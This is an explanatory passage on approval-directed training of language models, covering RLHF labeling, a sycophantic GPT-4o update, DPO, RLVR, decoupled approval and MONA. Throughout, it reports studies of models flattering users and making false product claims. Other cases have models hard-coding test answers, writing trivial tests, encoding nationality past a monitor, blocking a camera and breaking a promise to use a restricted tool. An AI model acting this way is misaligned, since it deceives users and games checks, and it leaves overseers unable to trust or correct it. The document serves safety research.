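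Suppose a user asks a chat model for help with an employment contract but doesn't say which country it is for. A labeler who rates only the immediate benefit to the user will mark the model down for asking which country, and a model trained with γ = 0 will learn not to ask. If the labeler also considers how the question helps the rest of the conversation, it may get the highest score, and γ = 0 causes no problem.

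Choosing step by step is also safer when the network's estimates are imperfect. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so all the scores may be too high or too low. This doesn't affect an agent that picks the highest score, but an agent that adds up scores over time may go in circles to collect small positive ones, or finish early to avoid negative ones. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations in small grid worlds, and the two ways of choosing performed differently in 75 of them. In 73 of those, this bias correctly predicted which would do better. The comparisons came from a program that judged by advantage, so the simulations support the mathematics but don't test whether people judge this way.

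Under this interpretation, human raters have to know the best response available in each situation and how much is lost by giving a different one, which is close to what Christiano asked of Hugh. Knox and colleagues report that advantage fit real people's choices better than summed reward in their earlier work, but they accept that it doesn't describe all human preferences. The definition also assumes that the model acts optimally afterwards. Asking which country the contract is for helps only if the model will use the answer well, and a labeler who sees a single response can't know whether it will.

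### What labelers had time to judge

OpenAI's labelers were poorly equipped to judge that far ahead. Ouyang and colleagues at first had them mark whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Labelers also couldn't see where a response would appear. They spent longer on each comparison than the 2017 contractors, who took a few seconds. The summarization data took thousands of hours, which works out to a few minutes per pair, still far less than the hours of thought, with powerful assistants, that Christiano imagined for Hugh.

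People did most of this labeling without AI help. An early exception is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The books averaged more than 100,000 words, too many for a labeler to read before every comparison. The model summarized short passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Labelers judged each higher-level summary against the lower-level ones it was based on. Each judgment would have cost over 50 times as much if labelers had read the whole book first.

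Wu and colleagues describe the method as a form of iterated amplification, so Christiano's plan to strengthen the overseer directly shaped this experiment. They also made each summary its own episode, with no reward passing from one to another. Training therefore did not reward the model for writing a passage summary that would make a later summary easier to score. They gave the practical reason that the comparisons concerned individual summaries.

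The labeler in this scheme sees what the model sees, which is all that Christiano's example of the diamond in one of two boxes required, but that wasn't always enough. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. A labeler who saw only the same passage might well have approved. The best model's summaries received a score of 6 out of 7 a little over 5% of the time, but on average they were much worse than human-written summaries.

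### When users liked the wrong answers

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Users liked the new version in a small trial before release, but some expert testers, who talked at length with each new model, felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision.

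The clicks were recorded approval, and the testers' unease was closer to considered approval. The trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on the same kind of quick reaction that the update had rewarded. Unlike a labeler, a user who asks whether to quit a job has a personal stake in the answer and may want to hear yes. Myopic optimization doesn't prevent this, since a flattering answer gets its thumbs-up immediately. But the clicks may not have been the main cause. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, may have combined to produce the behavior.

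Controlled experiments can separate these causes better. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and randomly assigned about 400 people to the resulting versions, which they used to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. The version instructed to put accuracy above agreement was accurate 82% of the time when simulated users challenged its answers, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version. But people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the model without special instructions, so they penalized frankness more clearly than they rewarded extra flattery.

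In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on such ratings. Their chatbot advised a shopper choosing among three products, and only the chatbot could see the products' features. When the shopper rated the advice right after the conversation, training raised the ratings but lowered the real value of the purchases, until the average purchase was worse than buying nothing. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed when none of them did.

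The researchers then changed only the timing of the rating. The shopper now rated the advice after seeing a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Satisfaction and real value then rose together. Hindsight was one of the aids Christiano had wanted Hugh to have, and here it made the recorded rating much more like a considered one. The shoppers in training were language models, which limits what the result shows about people, but the team reports that human participants in a separate study also did better with the chatbot trained on hindsight.

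In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It could do this in two quite different ways, and the statement doesn't specify which. OpenAI could ask users later whether an answer had served them well, as Liang and colleagues did with their simulated shoppers, and still train each answer on its own rating. Or it could reward an answer for how satisfied the user is in later conversations, which raises γ and gives the model an incentive to influence the user.

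## Training over many steps and the return of step-by-step approval

Since InstructGPT, developers have changed where a model's ratings come from and how much behavior each rating covers. Some of these changes bring training slightly closer to approval-direction, but the most important one, rewarding agents for the outcome of a long task, moves it much further away.

### New raters and longer tasks

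AI models that follow written principles now do some of the rating that contractors used to do. In May 2023 Anthropic published Claude's principles, which it calls a constitution. They drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and Anthropic's own research. *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture from the RLHF Book, describes the constitution as an input to training because the system that generates the training data samples principles from it.

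An AI rater can examine a response for longer than a contractor is paid to, and Christiano always expected overseers to need help from AI. But he wanted AI assistants to inform a person's judgment, not replace it as AI raters do. Principles written in advance are also the kind of early commitment he hoped to avoid, since an AI rater works from what its developers thought to write down, whereas Hugh could make a fresh judgment when something unforeseen came up.

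Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It starts from the best possible policy under RLHF's drift penalty, which is proportional to π₀ multiplied by e^(r/β). Solving that for the score gives β log(π/π₀), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$\hat{P}[y_1 \succ y_2] = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

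where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give the first response and a tenth as likely to give the second. The formula then implies that a rater prefers the first 61% of the time. Training adjusts the policy itself until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

DPO keeps the feature of InstructGPT that most resembles Arthur, since each response is still evaluated with a single judgment. In its basic form, though, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody rates the new behavior that the policy picks up during training. The Pong agents of 2017 learned their endless rallies under the same condition. The judgments may also come from a model instead of a person. *a list of research directions in character training* describes an open-source method from 2025 in which a stronger model, with a constitution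 in its context, acts as the teacher during the DPO stage, so the student learns that model's interpretation of the constitution.

Agents that write software or operate a computer learn largely from whether they completed the task. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for example by running tests on the code, and training reinforces the steps that led to a success. Nobody has to approve of those steps or even understand them, so an agent can find methods that no rater would have thought of, including ways to cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models into four games with built-in loopholes, which they often learned to exploit without being told to. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely do things like write the expected test answers directly into their code.

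Outcome-based training can also take the means into account. In a discussion under *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one participant argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. Another replies that the reward could also depend on how the agent achieved the outcome, and a third suggests scoring the whole record of the agent's reasoning against a constitution. Scoring the record this way would bring back a form of approval, but the agent would still learn to plan for a reward at the end.

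### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Christiano had noticed in 2014 that ignoring future ratings leaves one gap, because an action might still cause its own high rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried to close this gap in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), and called their method an instance of approval-direction.

A hypothetical office assistant can either do its work, which its user rates 0.9, or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating to arrive. The user rates pressing the button 0.1. If the user rates each action after the assistant takes it, pressing the button earns 10.1, so even an agent with γ = 0 learns to press it.

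Decoupled approval draws two actions independently from the same policy. The assistant carries out one, and the user rates the other. Pressing the button now inflates the rating of whichever action the user is rating. If the assistant presses it half the time, the average rating is 5.9 for working and 5.1 for pressing, so training favors working. The user doesn't need to know that the button exists, as long as she would disapprove of pressing it when asked.

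In a simulated 3D world built for studying tampering, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents did not and still performed well at the task. The approval came from a program that rated actions correctly, so the experiments tested the defense against tampering but not the quality of human judgment. The mathematical guarantee covers only tampering that shifts every rating by the same amount, so it would not cover an agent that persuades its user to like one particular action.

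### MONA's two kinds of reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, returned to step-by-step approval as a remedy for reward hacking that takes several steps. In their definition, at least two of the steps are each necessary for the high total reward. The earlier example of throwing a cloth over the dirty dishes fits, because the throw helps the agent only when the next step brings a good rating. The usual remedy is to spot the bad behavior and change the reward, which fails when the overseer can't spot it.

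The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximizes

$$r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

and MONA looks for the one that maximizes

$$r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)$$

Here *r^I* is the immediate reward and *r^A* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent still takes actions that only help later, but only when the overseer can see why they would help. This is Arthur's formula with Hugh's rating split into these two terms. The paper cites Christiano's 2014 essay as describing a similar conceptual target, and it makes that target precise and tests it.

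When ratings already account for an action's later benefits, an agent needs to maximize them one step at a time. Suppose the person watching the table-clearing robot rates fetching a tray 0.9 because of what the tray makes possible. A robot that maximizes the sum of its ratings can then increase its total by fetching trays repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study the general problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. It arises because reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means.

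Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each objective gives an agent an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if setting it directly would let the agent do better by its objective. An ordinary agent has this incentive for every later state and reward in the episode, but a MONA agent doesn't, because those states and rewards don't appear in the sum it maximizes. A MONA agent does have an incentive to control its present reward, including the approval, so it may still gain by making a bad action look promising to the person rating it. The theorem concerns only the objective, and a trained model could have picked up other aims during training.

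### Easy tests and a blocked camera

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, on short Python problems. In the first step of each episode, the model wrote test cases for the problem, and another language model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. In the second step, the model wrote a program and earned a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted toward the choice of tests.

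Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as a set in which every answer was the same. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. This pattern held on average over ten runs of each method with different random seeds. The team confirmed that the MONA models had also tried the cheating strategy during training, so they had not missed it. The setting was somewhat artificial because Gemini was already good at such problems. To leave it something to learn, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

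In a second experiment, the same model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The data was constructed so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more or less favorably depending on nationality, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

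The team used a grid world to vary how far ahead the agent planned. The agent is supposed to push one of two blocks into a hole. It earns 1 point for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view with one block can then push both into the hole. With perfect approval ratings, an agent that optimized one step at a time did what the designers wanted, while agents with a long enough horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the ratings, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon let the agent perform well without blocking the camera.

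The results at intermediate horizons suggest that developers could adjust γ gradually instead of choosing between γ = 0 and planning over the whole task. But the ratings were unusually good. The researchers computed them from a policy that already behaved as intended, then added noise that was not biased toward blocking the camera. A person who misunderstood the task, by contrast, might make the same mistake every time.

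### Foresight or hindsight

Reward hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from simulated outcomes instead of asking in advance whether the action looked sensible. Actions then earned high ratings for whatever made the simulation turn out well, including effects an overseer would have objected to. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out.

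This conflicts with the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which ratings given after a simulated purchase made a chatbot more honest. The two experiments concern different failures. Ratings given in hindsight expose false claims that sounded good at the time, a single-step problem that MONA can't fix. But they also make the reward depend on consequences again, and a capable agent may produce good-looking consequences in ways nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to stick to foresight and deal with single-step deception by other means, such as giving the overseer AI assistance. Their approach relies heavily on those other methods, which remain unproven for systems much more capable than their overseers.

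Hindsight is one of several ways to make the overseer better informed that also sacrifice some safety. Under the most cautious option in the paper, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself. Under a less restrictive one, she rates how useful the action would be if the agent carried on, which is how the researchers think of the ratings in their main experiments. She could also consult a prediction market, but the traders might foresee that a trick would succeed and bid up its rating without mentioning that it was a trick.

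MONA does not prevent failures within a single step, such as sycophancy. In the programming experiment, the model could also cheat within its second step by writing a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. Shorter steps give the model less opportunity to cheat this way, so the designers have to choose steps that an overseer can judge accurately and that are too small to do serious damage on their own. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

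MONA also probably makes agents less capable. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would have rated it poorly. Christiano had accepted the same loss of capability for Arthur. Accepting this loss has no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. It makes more sense where a surprising plan with a high reward might be either brilliant or exploiting a mistake in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to catch and correct reward hacking as it appeared.

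### What the trained model is after

The question of what training rewards is separate from the question of what the resulting model tries to do, and a distinction Abram Demski drew in 2018 helps with the second. Suppose an agent is considering a plan to deceive its overseer. The plan looks good if the agent wants to cause a high rating, because the overseer will be pleased once she has been fooled, but it looks bad if the agent judges plans by the standards she holds now, because she doesn't want to be deceived. Christiano meant Arthur to work in the second way.

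Building such an agent is difficult because no person can inspect every plan a fast system considers. The system therefore needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, which may differ from her in important cases and can't evaluate ideas she doesn't understand. Christiano hoped that iterated amplification would solve both problems. Critics doubt that it or his related training methods would work well enough to produce very capable AI. Some of them would still keep the idea of approval-direction, since people sometimes act this way. For example, a woman who is proud of her honesty because her grandmother valued it is unlikely to lie to win her grandmother's praise.

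Other researchers question whether a trained model has to care about ratings in either sense. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the rewarded behavior, and that may have nothing to do with wanting reward. In a well-known experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. It learned to run to the right rather than to seek the reward, and it kept running right when the coin was elsewhere.

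Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test for the aim directly. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores its output. Good behavior alone can't reveal this, since a model that wants to help its users and a model that wants a high score act alike whenever helping scores well. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

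$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

where *f* is the style in question. A positive gap means that the model sides with its grader. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with an invented European law.

They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader, the gap changed much less.

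The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a case with more at stake, in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

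To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority, and on short Python tasks the measure identified the right authority each time. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The evidence that some training produces reward-seeking is strong, but how far this extends to other models is uncertain. The trend in o3 was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the tested versions did not include the one OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but the effect did not appear.

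An approval-directed agent would also score highly on this measure if its overseer were the grader, since it does whatever it expects her to rate highly. The o3 result is worrying because the grader's preferences differed from those of the people in charge, and the model increasingly followed the grader, although considered approval would have come from the people. The experiment also can't show which side of Demski's distinction the model falls on, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

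Theoretical work suggests why reward-seeking might spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest example, the reward depends only on the quality of an action, yet a trait that tends to accompany good actions also becomes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure, because working out what the grader wants raises reward on almost every task, whereas a trick for passing one kind of test helps only on that kind. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very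 rare. However, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes such motives as far from certain to arise, partly because developers can change the instructions a model sees in training so that well-intentioned behavior scores nearly as well.

MONA would create the same pressure, since predicting the overseer's approval helps the model get a good rating at every step. Training would give the model no reason to accept a worse rating now to get better ones later. But a model that had come to value high ratings in themselves might do so after deployment, if it saw a chance to influence the people who rate it.
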